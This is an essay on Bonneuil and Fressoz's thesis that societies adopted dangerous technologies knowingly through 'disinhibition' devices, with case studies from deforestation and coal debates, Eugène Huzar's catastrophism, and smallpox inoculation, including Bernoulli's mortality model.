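# Technological risk as a historical pattern: Bonneuil and Fressoz on the Anthropocene, the "joyous apocalypse" and AI

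## The books, their authors and the claim

Christophe Bonneuil and Jean-Baptiste Fressoz are French historians of science, technology and the environment. They hold that people saw many of the dangers of industry early, debated them in public, and went ahead because laws, experts, technical standards and reassuring theories made the dangers look acceptable. Fressoz calls this process disinhibition. The two historians dispute the familiar account in which people built factories, railways and chemical plants without grasping the consequences and recognised them only in the late twentieth century. Their cases include smallpox prevention, the chemical industry, gas lighting, steam power and railways. Other writers have since applied the argument to artificial intelligence, which is not the subject of either historian's main books.

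### The books

Fressoz took up the question in two articles of 2007, while attached to the European University Institute in Florence and the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a graduate school in Paris. In *The Gas Lighting Controversy* (2007), Fressoz studied disputes over gas in nineteenth-century Paris and London to ask whether the "risk society" belongs only to recent decades. *Beck Back in the 19th Century* (2007) challenges the German sociologist Ulrich Beck.

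These early articles differ in tone from the later work. In 2007 Fressoz concluded that the people historians had described as resisting progress had in fact helped to make technologies safer, and he suggested that historians might work out which kinds of regulation had performed best. By 2012 he was emphasizing how regulation got people to accept a dangerous technology. The two emphases are compatible, since a lawsuit can force a factory to clean up while a permit keeps it open, but quoting only the later work leaves out the more hopeful part of his argument.

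Fressoz (2011) set out the central idea in *La désinhibition moderne*, an article connected with a course on the political and cultural history of the Anthropocene that he taught with Bonneuil at EHESS. *L'Apocalypse joyeuse*, the book that made the argument known, was published by Seuil in Paris in 2012, when Fressoz had a post at Imperial College London. He and Bonneuil published *L'événement anthropocène* in 2013. The English translations appeared in reverse order, with *The Shock of the Anthropocene* in 2016 and *Happy Apocalypse*, translated by David Broder, in 2024. Fressoz had finished the argument of *Happy Apocalypse* twelve years before the translation and aimed it at the sociology of the 1980s and 1990s, though the book may look like a response to current events.

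The joint book looks beyond particular inventions to the whole economy that grew up around them. Verso (2024), the English publisher of both books, describes it as an attack on a concept that "pushed capital and war out of the picture". Fressoz's energy history, *Sans transition* (2024, in English *More and More and More*), is similarly sceptical of the present-day promise of an energy transition. It argues that societies have added new energy sources to old ones without replacing them. According to Verso's summary, Fressoz also traces the idea of an "energy transition" to industries that wanted to prolong fossil fuel use.

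The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity alters the Earth as a whole. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen popularised the word in the early 2000s as the name of a new geological epoch, but geologists rejected a proposal to make it official in March 2024. The proposal would have ended the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago, and placed the boundary in the mud of Crawford Lake in Canada, where plutonium from nuclear tests marks the year 1950, according to ABC 17 News in *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth's history rejected, scientists say*. Approval needed 60 per cent of the eighteen members of the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which is responsible for the most recent stretch of geological time. Twelve voted against, four voted in favour and two abstained, according to IBB-CSIC (2024), a botanical institute in Barcelona. The University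 of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* records that members of the working group behind the proposal complained of procedural irregularities, but the parent bodies upheld the vote on 20 March. The joint statement of the international geological union (IUGS) and its commission on stratigraphy (ICS) says the term will remain "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system".

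The vote settles little for Bonneuil and Fressoz. It concerned a line in sediment from the middle of the twentieth century, whereas Fressoz dates the Anthropocene from the end of the eighteenth and wants to know which decisions caused it. The two historians themselves object to the word because it blames "humanity" for what particular groups did.

### The awakening story

Beck's *Risikogesellschaft* was in press when the Chernobyl reactor melted down in 1986. The historian of science Angela Creager recalls in *Revisiting Risk Society* that by the time the English translation appeared in 1992, readers took it largely as a commentary on Chernobyl and the other technological accidents of those years. The theory is broader and starts from a change in what societies fight over. While material need is pressing, politics centers on the distribution of wealth, and people put up with the side effects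 of industry in order to escape poverty. Once welfare states have eased the need, that justification weakens, and a conflict over who bears the dangers joins the older one over who gets the goods. Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the book's opening chapter, dates the start of this change in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest and describes it as still under way.

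Beck argues that the kind of danger has changed too. Risk itself is old, but the risks Columbus ran were personal, and anyone could smell a medieval street. People cannot sense radioactivity or toxins in food, so they know of them only through science, which gives scientists, lawyers and journalists great power over what counts as dangerous. The new hazards cross borders and can injure people not yet born. Sooner or later they also harm those who profit from them, which Beck calls the boomerang effect. The arrangements that had made industrial accidents manageable no longer work, because nobody can calculate the odds and sell insurance; Beck's example is the nuclear power station. In *World at Risk*, a 2008 lecture, he reduced the list to three features: global risks have no single location, they cannot be calculated, and money cannot make good the harm.

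The attitude changes with the danger. Beck writes, "Modernization is becoming reflexive; it is becoming its own theme." Reflexivity here means a society's capacity to examine and worry about the consequences of its own actions. Industrial society was concerned with how to produce more, while the society that succeeds it has to consider how its own production affects it.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens gives a similar account. In an interview with the website Edge, he distinguishes external risk (flood, famine, earthquake, a bad harvest) from manufactured risk, which science and technology create. Giddens says that people worried about external risk for hundreds of years, and that the shift to worrying more about "what we've done to nature" came "probably only in the last 50 or so years". He uses "reflexivity" more broadly than Beck does. According to the encyclopedia entry *Giddens,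 Anthony*, it covers the self-monitoring of both individuals and institutions, which intensifies as tradition loses its hold, and in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) Giddens put it at the heart of "late" or "radicalized" modernity.

Fressoz objects to this narrative on both historical and political grounds. In *Modernity and the Climate Crisis*, an excerpt from *Happy Apocalypse*, Fressoz calls it "not so much" false as "unspecific". Blaming modernity in general means that no particular ministry, company or profession is held responsible. The claim that environmental concern is new also leaves out the people who fought factories two centuries ago and those who defeated them. In *The Lessons of Disasters*, an essay that followed the Fukushima nuclear accident, Fressoz (2011) adds that the theory revives the idea of progress it claims to reject, with awareness now advancing instead of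 machinery. Japan had a structured green movement, some of the world's strictest environmental standards, free elections and an independent press, but Fressoz argues that reflexivity, however defined, did not stop the country from building dozens of reactors on a seismic archipelago.

Boudia and Jas (2007) wrote the introduction, *Risk and Risk society in Historical Perspective*, to the journal issue that carried the article on Beck. They point out that sociologists kept placing the great break about thirty years in the past, which is roughly as far back as an average adult can remember.

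Some of this criticism fits Beck less well than Fressoz suggests. Beck says that industrial pollution is "not at all new" and that it merely "remained unnoticed for a long time" while people struggled out of poverty. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether it really went unnoticed, which historians can check in the archives. Beck also says that treating modern hazards as ordinary calculable risks is "a false but nevertheless very effective way of legitimizing them", which is close to Fressoz's own idea. They differ on timing. Beck thinks risk calculation suited the local accidents of the nineteenth century and broke down later, whereas Fressoz thinks it helped push through contested technologies from the start. Beck's position is stronger on the danger itself. Fressoz's 2007 article finds nineteenth-century counterparts for most of the supposedly new features, including a giant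 Paris gasholder that opponents called uninsurable, but a gas explosion does not threaten all life on the planet. Fressoz has conceded in reply to a critic that the aim was never to show that nothing has changed.

### Disinhibition

In ordinary use, disinhibition is the loosening of a restraint, as when someone drinks and says too much. The word presupposes that the restraint was there. Fressoz chose it because it covers two moments at once: reflexivity, in which people contemplate a danger, and what the French text calls *passer outre*, going ahead regardless, in which the danger becomes normal. A device, in this vocabulary, is any particular means of getting from the first moment to the second. The sociologist Yannick Barthe reviewed the French book in *Aux risques du passé* (2012), and Fressoz's reply, which appeared with the review, lists several:

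- the extension of the notion of risk to life itself;
- committees of experts who managed innovations and imposed them for the good of the nation;
- medical theories that traced illness to social conditions and no longer to the surroundings;
- money compensation for pollution;
- the safety standard.

A twentieth-century case shows the two moments. Fressoz recounts that in the late 1940s toxicologists warned governments that certain synthetic molecules raise the risk of cancer at any dose. A consensus formed that they should be kept out of food, and in 1958 the United States enacted a ban, the Delaney Clause. In the 1970s, however, regulators turned to cost-benefit analysis and to tolerance thresholds such as the "acceptable daily intake". If a substance does harm at every dose, no threshold can be safe, and the figure reflects how many cancers regulators will accept in return for the economic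 benefit. Regulators could therefore allow these substances without denying the danger. A defender of thresholds would answer that they also limit exposure, and Fressoz does not say what exposure would have been without them.

A device can be a conservation rule and not look like a concession to industry. After the Second World War, international treaties adopted the "maximum sustainable yield", the largest catch that a fish stock can supposedly bear year after year. Catches rose from 20 million tonnes in 1950 to 80 million in 1970. The models behind the quotas left out the structure of fish populations and the decline of marine ecosystems, and within a few decades stocks had collapsed widely.

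Fressoz insists on the plural and on the word "little" in the phrase *petites désinhibitions modernes*, "little modern disinhibitions". He is arguing against a tradition that traces the ecological crisis to a single outlook, whether Christianity, as the historian Lynn White did, or the mechanical view of nature that came with the scientific revolution, as Carolyn Merchant did. Fressoz sees instead "a mass of little coups de force, imposed situations and normalised exceptions", each improvised to get past a particular obstacle. Barthe had complained that the actors in the book stay vague, and Fressoz names some in his reply, including the French trade bureau of the 1770s, the vaccine committee and the prefects of the 1800s, the Paris health council, and chemical manufacturers such as Jean-Antoine Chaptal, who was also minister of the interior. Readers can check claims on this scale by looking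 up what a particular decree changed and who asked for it, which they can't do for the claim that "modernity" caused the climate crisis.

Fressoz's definition of disinhibitions is ambiguous about intent, which causes problems later. He introduces them as things "considered in terms of their effects", so a rule written in good faith counts if it made a dangerous technology easier to adopt. A few lines earlier, though, he describes people producing ignorance and reassuring knowledge "in a calculated way". Effects are easier to document than calculation, and evidence that a rule had this effect does not show that anyone intended it. A regulator who wanted a safer boiler could have written the same regulation as one who wanted to quiet the neighbours.

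The French title literally means "the joyous apocalypse". Barthe explains it by comparing the devices to powerful tranquillisers. Under their influence, people take the road to the abyss "avec joie" (with joy). Another explanation appears in the heading over Fressoz's reply, *réfléchir sans rien changer* (to reflect without changing anything).

### The claim in steps

Neither historian numbers the argument, but it has six parts, and each could be wrong on its own.

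1. People knew of the danger, or had serious grounds to suspect it, while the technology was still new. This fails if the warnings came only from eccentrics, or only with hindsight.
2. The worry carried weight. It led to lawsuits, petitions, official inquiries and hesitation, so that public confidence in the technology could not be taken for granted.
3. Identifiable people supplied the missing confidence by means of particular devices. The rival explanation is that the technology spread because it was useful and profitable, and would have done so without them.
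4. The devices, including many that officials presented as protection, generally had the effect of legitimising a fait accompli, that is, a technology already in place to which the rules then adjusted. "Generally" is Fressoz's own qualification, and it leaves room for rules that did protect people.
5. After an accident, new explanations and new ways of assigning blame played down what had happened, so that the project could continue.
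6. Present-day societies work in much the same way, and awareness of a danger is therefore no sign that a society will avoid it.

Letters, court files and newspapers can establish the first two steps. The third and fourth are causal, so they require some idea of what would have happened without the device, which is much harder to find out. The sixth is an inference from old cases to new ones. Barthe accepts the first step but not the last, arguing that societies have become more reflexive even if they were never blind.

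## What people knew about the dangers before 1900

Bonneuil and Fressoz devote a chapter of *The Shock of the Anthropocene* to what they call the grammars of environmental reflexivity, their main evidence for the first step of their argument, that people knew of the dangers early. A grammar is a set of scholarly ideas, usually from one science such as medicine or chemistry, that carried rules of conduct. People used it to tell clean from foul and lasting from wasteful, and to decide whose way of life was at fault. Fressoz describes six grammars in his 2015 essay *Losing the Earth Knowingly*. He allows that someone else might divide the list differently, and he warns against calling the societies that used these ideas "green".

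### Air, water and places

Eighteenth-century doctors, following the ancient Greek treatise *Airs, Waters, Places*, used the Latin word *circumfusa* ("surrounding things") for everything around the body. They believed that bad air or water could weaken a whole people, and that human activity could spoil both. The abbé Dubos explained the degeneration of the Romans this way in 1714, pointing to the loss of the city's great sewer and the growing number of alum mines in the plain around it. By the same reasoning, a town full of workshops was as unhealthy as a swamp or a prison.

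The police put this theory into practice. Nicolas Delamare, a Paris police commissioner, cited the Greek treatise to justify police control over streets, food, water and workshops. In 1810 a decree replaced much of this control with permits, and doctors close to the government came to argue that social conditions affected health more than fumes did.

The old theory wrongly blamed vapours for many diseases that germs cause, but it encouraged caution, and anyone who believed it had reason to object to an acid works next door. Fressoz concludes that French industry grew in spite of prevailing medical opinion. The history of the word "environment" makes this early concern easy to miss. In the 1850s and 1860s, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer gave the word its scientific sense of the circumstances that act on an organism, an idea he probably took from the naturalist Lamarck. Governments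 set up environment ministries only in the 1970s, so concern about the environment can seem equally recent.

### Forests and climate

"Climate" originally meant a band of latitude. By the eighteenth century, scholars were using it for the conditions of a particular place, including its rain, wind, soil, vegetation and smoke. In this sense, people could change a climate by clearing forests and draining marshes. The naturalist Buffon, in *Les Époques de la nature*, thought this was mostly good. He compared a Europe made mild by centuries of farming with a wild America, and expected that people would one day be able to set the temperature to suit themselves.

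In *The Fragile Climate of Modernity*, Fressoz and Locher (2014) trace how this optimism turned into alarm, first on the plantation islands. Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor, had held that trees take up water and give it back through their pores, so fewer trees would mean less rain. From the 1760s, colonial officials in Mauritius and the British Caribbean blamed falling rainfall on forest clearing. When Pierre Poivre became intendant of Mauritius in 1766, his instructions were to "restore the rain" by conserving the forest.

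France's forests shrank from some 18 million hectares in 1550 to 9 million in 1789. Revolutionary governments then sold off the woods of the Church and of exiled nobles and freed private owners from regulation. In the *Moniteur universel*, the chemist Antoine-Alexis Cadet de Vaux blamed the dry summer of 1800 on man, who had altered the surface of the earth and so the course of the atmosphere. The Consulate, the government of the day, required official permission to clear woodland, partly to protect the climate.

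In April 1821, after a terrible winter, France's interior minister wrote to every prefect about cooling air, storms and floods, which people attributed in part to deforestation. The prefects had mayors question old people, peasants, millers and amateur meteorologists. The replies went to the Académie des sciences, which refused to draw a firm conclusion because most contained no proper measurements (Fressoz 2007, *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century*). In 1836 a deputy proposed abolishing the rule that required permission to clear forest. François Arago, an astronomer and deputy, answered that if the Assembly freed clearing "it might be that one day you may regret it", and described hail, torrents and floods. The Assembly set up a committee chaired by Arago. Two years later he had to admit that meteorology could not settle the matter, and several deputies accused him of using uncertainty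 to delay the repeal. Many people blamed severe floods in 1855 and 1856 on bare mountainsides, and a consensus then formed behind a reforestation law, which passed in 1860.

Of the six cases, this one best supports the claim that worry had influence, but it is weaker evidence that people knew the dangers. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia caused several years of strange seasons and bad harvests in Europe, and learned societies in France, Switzerland and Britain investigated whether human beings, rather than a volcano, were changing the climate. Some of those who blamed human activity also had a political motive. In France, blaming deforestation meant blaming the Revolution, which suited the restored monarchy. In England, the horticulturalist John Williams argued in 1806 that new hedges and pastures had made the country colder and wetter, so the dispute there was over enclosure. Fressoz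 and Locher say that the change the minister feared in 1821 "bears no relation to contemporary global change".

Belief in a fragile climate could be a reason to leave a landscape alone, but it also helped justify conquering and remaking one. French doctors held that "Eastern barbarism" had ruined the climate of North Africa and that colonists would repair it. A Climatological Society opened in Algiers in 1864, and by 1876 its secretary estimated that settlers had planted more than two million eucalyptus trees in under ten years.

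After about 1850 the fear of man-made climate change faded. Coal made forests less vital to the economy. Geologists and astronomers came to accept the ice ages, which seemed to show that cycles beyond human influence controlled the climate. Pasteur's germs replaced bad air as the explanation of disease. Fressoz and Locher also point to the founders of sociology, who wanted social causes for social facts. Some of this was better science. People stopped worrying without anyone having to deliberately reassure them, which matters for a theory that attributes so much to devices of reassurance.

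### Kelp, soil and sewage

Naturalists from Linnaeus to Thoreau wrote of an "economy of nature" in which every creature has a function and the loss of one disturbs the rest. Gilbert White, an English parson and naturalist, wrote in 1789 that the loss of earthworms "would make a lamentable chasm". The French writer Bernardin de Saint-Pierre thought that destroying the smallest genus of plants might undo part, or perhaps all, of the harmony of the globe.

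People outside the learned world used the idea too. In the 1770s glassmakers on the Normandy coast harvested kelp and burned it for soda. Fishermen complained in a memorandum to the Academy of Sciences that kelp held fish eggs in place, helped fertilisation and sheltered the young from waves and predators. By then the crown had been protecting forests and fisheries for a century, through Colbert's forest ordinance and the Marine Ordinance of 1681, with penalties from fines to prison and corporal punishment. The state's need for ship timber and fish was reason enough for both laws, and they are older than Linnaeus, so his theory cannot have inspired them.

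A fourth grammar came from chemistry. Each harvest takes minerals out of the soil, which stays fertile only if something, usually dung, puts them back. In 1770 the English farming writer Arthur Young was working out the right balance of pasture and tillage. The German chemist Justus von Liebig made the problem look worse with his law of the minimum, which holds that the scarcest nutrient limits the crop, so a field with plenty of nitrogen can still fail for want of potassium. Towns concentrated people and their excrement and did not send the minerals back. Liebig expected this to end in the collapse of European societies and thought Rome had fallen for the same reason. He accused Britain, the great importer of guano (seabird droppings used as fertiliser), of robbing other countries of their fertility: "Like a vampire it hangs on the breast of Europe". Marx took up the argument in the third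 volume of *Capital*, where he criticised large capitalist farms for breaking the circulation of matter between society and the soil. In 1843 the early French socialist Pierre Leroux designed the Circulus, a utopia whose members would live by keeping that circulation going.

Reuse of waste was widespread. In the 1860s nearly 100,000 people in France made a living by collecting rags, bones and scrap metal, and until the end of the century excrement from the towns went to farms. Fressoz writes that the theories of the time "determined" ways of producing that were far more respectful of the environment than those of today. "Determined" is too strong, because rags and bones had a price and a rag-picker needed no theory of soils to sell them. The trade was not clean, either. In 1833 the contractor who ran the Paris excrement dump at Bondy wanted to get rid of the liquid so that he could sell the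 solids to farmers. He used a new kind of well, drilled into a permeable layer seventy metres down, which took in 200 cubic metres on its first day. The Prefect of Police, fearing for the city's groundwater a year after a cholera epidemic, closed it at once. The experts of the city's health council replied that deep currents would carry the filth far away, a claim based on geology that Fressoz considers rather doubtful.

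### Energy and coal

Critics of industry also drew on the study of energy to argue that an economy can grow richer in money while using up the fuel it depends on. Sergei Podolinsky, a Ukrainian socialist, compared pasture with wheat fields and found that farming returned more energy per unit put in when people and animals did more of the work than when coal-fired machines did. In 1884 the Scottish scholar Patrick Geddes complained that economists counted only the useful work of a steam engine and ignored the 90 per cent of the energy that it wasted. Fressoz names no law or practice that followed. His subtitle also places the six grammars "around 1800", which does not fit the one about energy, because these authors wrote in the 1880s and after, when Britain had been burning coal on a large scale for generations. Their work is therefore evidence of doubts while industry was growing, not at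 its start.

Fear of running out of coal dates back to at least the eighteenth century. Frederick II of Prussia, who encouraged the move from wood to coal, ordered a report in 1784 on how long Berlin's supply would last. In 1819 Chaptal, a chemical manufacturer and former minister, argued that France had too little coal to waste on gas lighting. The House of Lords set up inquiries into British reserves in 1822 and 1829. In 1860 Benjamin Disraeli opposed a free trade treaty with France because he thought British coal would last only three or four centuries, and he wanted a heavy export duty. William Gladstone, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, cited geologists who estimated that it would last more than a thousand years, and the treaty went through. Stanley Jevons's *The Coal Question* (1865) therefore joined a long-running dispute.

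Fressoz takes this as a sign that politicians' time horizons had shrunk sharply, from centuries to decades. A plainer explanation for some of it is that the forecasts kept failing. The United States had not run out of oil by 1941. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned of a world shortage of nitrate fertiliser, and within about fifteen years German chemists were making it from nitrogen in the air. But reassuring estimates could mislead too. In 1913 a geological congress in Toronto produced the first estimate of the world's coal. It counted seams down to 4,000 feet, where earlier practice had stopped at 2,200, and defined "probable reserves" loosely, so its total was six times higher than other estimates of the time.

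### Eugène Huzar and the end of the world

The six grammars are a historian's arrangement, but in the 1850s Eugène Huzar brought many of the same fears together himself. Huzar was a French lawyer with republican politics and some medical training. As a student he saw an explosion kill a man who was experimenting with solidifying carbon dioxide, and he concluded that human beings, as they learned to harness the energy of matter, would one day bring about a final catastrophe. He set out this theory in *La fin du monde par la science* (The End of the World by Science, 1855) and developed it in a longer sequel, *L'Arbre de la science* (The Tree of Knowledge, 1857). Almost all that follows comes from Fressoz, who brought Huzar back to historians' attention.

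"I wage war on neither science nor progress", Huzar wrote. He thought progress necessary and expected it to accelerate, because science feeds industry and industry gives scientists new things to observe, until every worker is also an experimenter and an inventor. But because science is experimental, he argued, scientists find out what an action does only after taking it. He called this *science impresciente*, science without foresight. People could live with this defect while their powers were small, but he thought those powers were growing faster than foresight and that the gap would sooner or later be fatal. In his view, science was making death, once sporadic, "epidemic", and he pointed to the railways, where events too slight for anyone to notice killed passengers by the dozen.

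Huzar's second premise was that the earth seems infinite and human action trivial to a primitive man, but science reverses the proportions and makes the planet small. He compared the earth to a living body, with deforestation as its baldness and mines as its aneurysms. When critics told him that human beings had only scratched the skin, he replied that a simple scratch sometimes kills.

Eugène Huzar feared that technology could cause several kinds of catastrophe. Digging out coal might shift the earth's center of gravity and tilt its axis. Canals between the oceans might disturb the currents and cause terrible floods. In a century or two, railways, steamboats and factories everywhere would give off enormous quantities of carbon dioxide, and with the forests gone this could "trouble a little the world's harmony". He thought the most likely disaster was a future substance able to set fire to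 water, which would burn the oceans and destroy organic life.

Modern readers can easily make too much of Huzar's passage on carbon dioxide. He says that the gas will upset a balance but doesn't mention heat, and the scientists who showed that it traps heat were only then beginning their experiments. His other forecasts were wrong. No flood came after the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and all the coal ever mined has far too little mass to tip the planet. Anyone who lists enough disasters will probably get one right. Fressoz doesn't treat Huzar as a prophet either, and argues that he took each element from disputes his readers already knew, over vaccination, railways, chemical works and deforestation, though combining them was new.

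Huzar's proposals have aged better than his physics. When scientists told him that his fears were groundless, he answered that on such important matters they should have to prove a canal or a mine harmless before anyone dug it. He wanted a new science of the laws that keep the globe in equilibrium, and a world council, the *édilité planétaire*, a name that recalls the magistrates who looked after the streets and buildings of ancient Rome. The council would license important experiments and decide whether a nation might fell its forests, extract coal or cut through an isthmus. Citizens would choose its members from the scientific elite, and a telegraph network would keep it informed of everything important in the world. Fressoz calls the scheme technocratic. Huzar expected it only to delay the end, since the council would depend on the same experimental science. He thought a real cure needed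 some kind of intuition or "prescience", which he left for a third book that never appeared.

Huzar also held that every religion preserves the memory of a fall, and that all these memories refer to one real event, in which science destroyed an earlier advanced civilisation. He believed Eden had been such a civilisation and that history was repeating itself.

Huzar's first book came out in April 1855, a month before the Universal Exhibition opened in Paris and drew five million visitors to its machines. By 1865 it had gone through three editions. Father Félix drew partly on Huzar for a series of sermons at Notre-Dame on the dangers of progress without religion, and critics accused the poet Lamartine of plagiarising Huzar's theory about Eden. Fressoz reports that every major periodical reviewed the book and that most praised it highly. This may overstate the praise, because at least one of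 the admiring lines he quotes comes from the opening pages of Huzar's own sequel, where an author would naturally choose the kindest. Dickens's magazine *Household Words* gave the book a long, unfriendly review. The announcement of *La fin du monde par la science* (2008), a reissue of selected texts edited by Fressoz and the historian François Jarrige, presents Huzar's forecasts as contrary to the prevailing views of the time. There is little sign that his many readers adopted his ideas.

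### Who worried, and about what

Concern of some kind was common among educated people. The French National Assembly discussed climate change in 1791, 1821 and 1836, and ministers, academicians and provincial learned societies all took it up. Fressoz also relies on other historians' work, drawing on Donald Worster for the economy of nature and Richard Grove for the colonial islands. Research in the field remains active. Devred (2025), in *L'envers du progrès*, reviews a new two-volume environmental history of France, co-written by Fressoz, that takes stock of twenty-five years of research.

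There is less evidence of what workers knew. Fressoz searched three working-class newspapers of the 1840s and found very few articles on accidents or health hazards at work, and these repeated what the hygienists were saying. Complaints about pollution came from the urban middle class and, in the country, from farmers and wealthy landlords. Distrust spread later in the century, through worries about consumer goods. In the 1860s François-Vincent Raspail, a popular medical writer, warned his readers that industry was exposing them to small doses of arsenic, white lead and mercury that the government's toxicologists missed. Manuals on detecting adulterated food multiplied, and in 1889 a private company was paying chemists to test food and label it. It is therefore too simple to say that "society knew". Bonneuil and Fressoz object to blaming "humanity", and the same objection applies to the "we"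 in Fressoz's conclusion that "we entered the Anthropocene knowingly".

Bonneuil (2023), in *Le global et le planétaire*, disputes the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's claim that awareness of the planet as a whole began between 1962 and 1972. He cites the American diplomat George Perkins Marsh, who in 1864 ranked human action among the geological forces. He also cites the geologist Thomas Chamberlin, who in 1907 observed that forecasts of how long the earth would stay habitable had been common for centuries, and that habitability depends on a narrow range of temperature. For an earlier period, he draws on Lydia Barnett's study of early modern writers who read the biblical Flood as proof that human sin could alter the physical earth. Bonneuil warns against treating such people as heroic forerunners of today's Earth system science, because many belonged to imperial elites and were thinking about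 how to keep their empires going.

People had good grounds for believing that smoke harmed the neighbours, that bare hillsides caused floods in the valleys, and that towns were wasting what the soil needed. But no one in 1800 knew that carbon dioxide warms the climate, and when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the size of the effect in 1896, he thought a warmer world would be rather pleasant. The word "knowingly" is therefore wrong about warming, the danger that now defines the Anthropocene for most readers, in the period when Fressoz says the Anthropocene began. His defenders can reply that people can have grounds for caution without knowing the right mechanism. French governments restricted forest clearing for decades based on a theory that Arago, its best-known advocate, admitted he could not prove, so uncertainty alone does not explain why they were so much more accommodating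 to factories.

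## Smallpox: probability and expert assurance

Fressoz's *Happy Apocalypse* discusses medicine before factories. Twice within fifty years, enthusiasts in France tried to persuade the public that healthy people should be infected with a disease to protect them against smallpox. In the 1750s and 1760s they relied on a calculation of risk, and very few people agreed to the procedure. After 1800 the state relied on a committee of experts who certified that a new procedure was harmless, and by 1803 vaccinators had treated nearly 500,000 people.

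### Inoculation and its death rate

Most people in eighteenth-century European cities caught smallpox, usually in childhood. It killed about one patient in seven or eight, though the death rate could range from one in forty in a mild epidemic to one in three in a bad one. Survivors were often scarred, and some went blind or deaf, but they almost never caught it again.

Inoculation made use of that immunity. The inoculator made a small cut in a healthy person's skin and put in pus from someone else's smallpox sore. The patient usually had a few days of fever and a few pustules, followed by lifelong protection. People in China and India had long practised versions of inoculation, and Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, wife of the English ambassador in Constantinople, brought the practice to England in 1721. But inoculation gave patients real smallpox, so some died and others could infect the people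 around them.

Estimates of the death rate from inoculation varied widely. In the Boston epidemic of 1721, 6 of 286 inoculated people died, or one in 48. The French mathematician and traveller Charles-Marie de La Condamine put the risk at one in 300 in 1754, and a London inoculation hospital published a figure of one in 593. Bernoulli argued in a popular essay, *Reflexions sur les avantages de l’inoculation* (1760), that the London figure might mean no risk at all, because about 700 of every 20,000 four-year-olds died each year, so about one in 660 would die in any given fortnight without inoculation.

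The Boston figures had a religious purpose. Many Puritans thought giving oneself a disease defied providence. The minister Cotton Mather and his allies answered that God governs the world by regular laws, so the lower death rate among the inoculated was evidence of God's will. In *Comment sommes-nous devenus modernes*, an essay on risk and expertise, Fressoz identifies this as the first use of quantified danger to justify inoculation.

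As Fressoz (2010) recounts in *Risk and the Masses*, La Condamine brought the argument to Paris, telling the Académie des sciences that a person's lifetime risk of dying of smallpox was 1 in 9, against 1 in 300 from inoculation, and that he could therefore demonstrate a father's duty to inoculate his son. He wanted to treat the question as arithmetic rather than leave it to moralists and theologians. The 1 in 9 figure was probably too high, since the mortality lists attributed about one death in 13 or 14 to smallpox, but even 1 in 13 is more than twenty times 1 in 300.

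### Bernoulli's model

La Condamine had compared the risk of a whole lifetime with the risk of a few weeks, and had ignored age. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician who had trained as a doctor, set out to calculate how many years of life smallpox cost. La Condamine supplied him with data. Bernoulli stayed in Basel, so La Condamine and a colleague read his work to the Academy in the spring of 1760. The full paper came out in 1766, and an English version with a modern commentary is in Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*.

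Bernoulli needed to know how many people at each age had not yet had smallpox, because only they could gain from inoculation. Nobody had counted them, so he worked the number out from two assumptions:

- a person who has not had smallpox has the same yearly risk of catching it, *p*, at every age;
- a person who catches it has the same risk of dying of it, *q*, at every age.

Let *S* be the share of survivors of age *a* who are still susceptible. At birth *S* is 1. As time passes, susceptible people catch the disease at the rate *p*, which lowers *S*. A fraction *q* of them die, which makes the whole living population a little smaller and so raises *S* slightly. Other diseases kill susceptible and immune people at the same rate, so they drop out of the calculation. This gives d*S*/d*a* = −*pS*(1 − *qS*), and the solution that starts from *S* = 1 is

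*S*(*a*) = 1 / [(1 − *q*)e^(*pa*) + *q*]

If smallpox never killed anyone (*q* = 0), the share would simply decay as e^(−*pa*).

Bernoulli took *p* = *q* = 1/8. He based *q* on observation but settled on *p* "after some thought", with little direct evidence. The formula then becomes 8/(7e^(*a*/8) + 1). He applied it to a table of deaths that the astronomer Edmond Halley had compiled from the records of Breslau (now Wrocław), and assumed that 1,000 of every 1,300 newborns reached their first birthday.

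| Age | Alive, with smallpox | Share of them still susceptible | Alive, if smallpox vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 100% | 1,300 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 1,017 |
| 5 | 732 | 57% | 780 |
| 10 | 661 | 31% | 728 |
| 20 | 598 | 9% | 678 |
| 25 | 565 | 5% | 644 |

The guess for *p* agrees well with the mortality lists: with these values, smallpox kills about 98 of the 1,300 by the age of 24, or one in thirteen. The last column is slightly too high because Bernoulli calculated it year by year. His exact formula gives 642 survivors at 25, a negligible difference.

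Adding up all the years lived and dividing by 1,300 gives a life expectancy at birth of 26 years and 7 months with smallpox and 29 years and 9 months without it, a gain of 3 years and 2 months. Without smallpox, half of the generation would be dead by the age of 24 years and 3 months, compared with 11 years and 5 months with it. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli’s epidemiological model revisited*, confirm the result with a shortcut. They divide the proportion of deaths due to smallpox by *p*, subtract this from life expectancy with smallpox, and divide the result by 1 − *q*, which gives (26.58 − 0.615) ÷ 0.875, or about 29 years and 8 months. Fressoz gives Bernoulli's gain as four years, but Bernoulli's own figure is closer to three, as it is in Trohler (2020).

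Bernoulli counted the deaths that inoculation caused. If it killed one in 200, which he called the very worst case, life expectancy would still reach 29 years and 7 months, a gain of three years. Boston had recorded a higher rate, one in 48, but the same method applied to that rate still gives a gain of about two and a half years. Inoculation would have to kill 10.6 per cent of newborns to do as much harm as good.

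Bernoulli wrote that even at that rate, inoculation would benefit society, because the extra deaths "would fall solely on children useless to the State" while more people reached working age. He estimated that France would gain 25,000 sixteen-year-olds a year if smallpox disappeared (his table implies about 22,000). Parents deciding whether to inoculate their child had no reason to weigh deaths this way.

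### D'Alembert's objection

Jean le Rond d'Alembert, a mathematician who had co-edited the *Encyclopédie*, attacked Bernoulli's paper at the Academy on 12 November 1760. He did not oppose inoculation, but he argued that an average gain for a population did not give any individual a reason to act. The danger of inoculation is immediate, whereas the danger of natural smallpox is spread over a lifetime and looks smaller the further off it is. No theorem determines how to weigh one against the other, a difficulty that also affects probability estimates of AI catastrophe. Bernoulli had asked in passing whether all years of life are equally valuable, but his measure treated them as equal.

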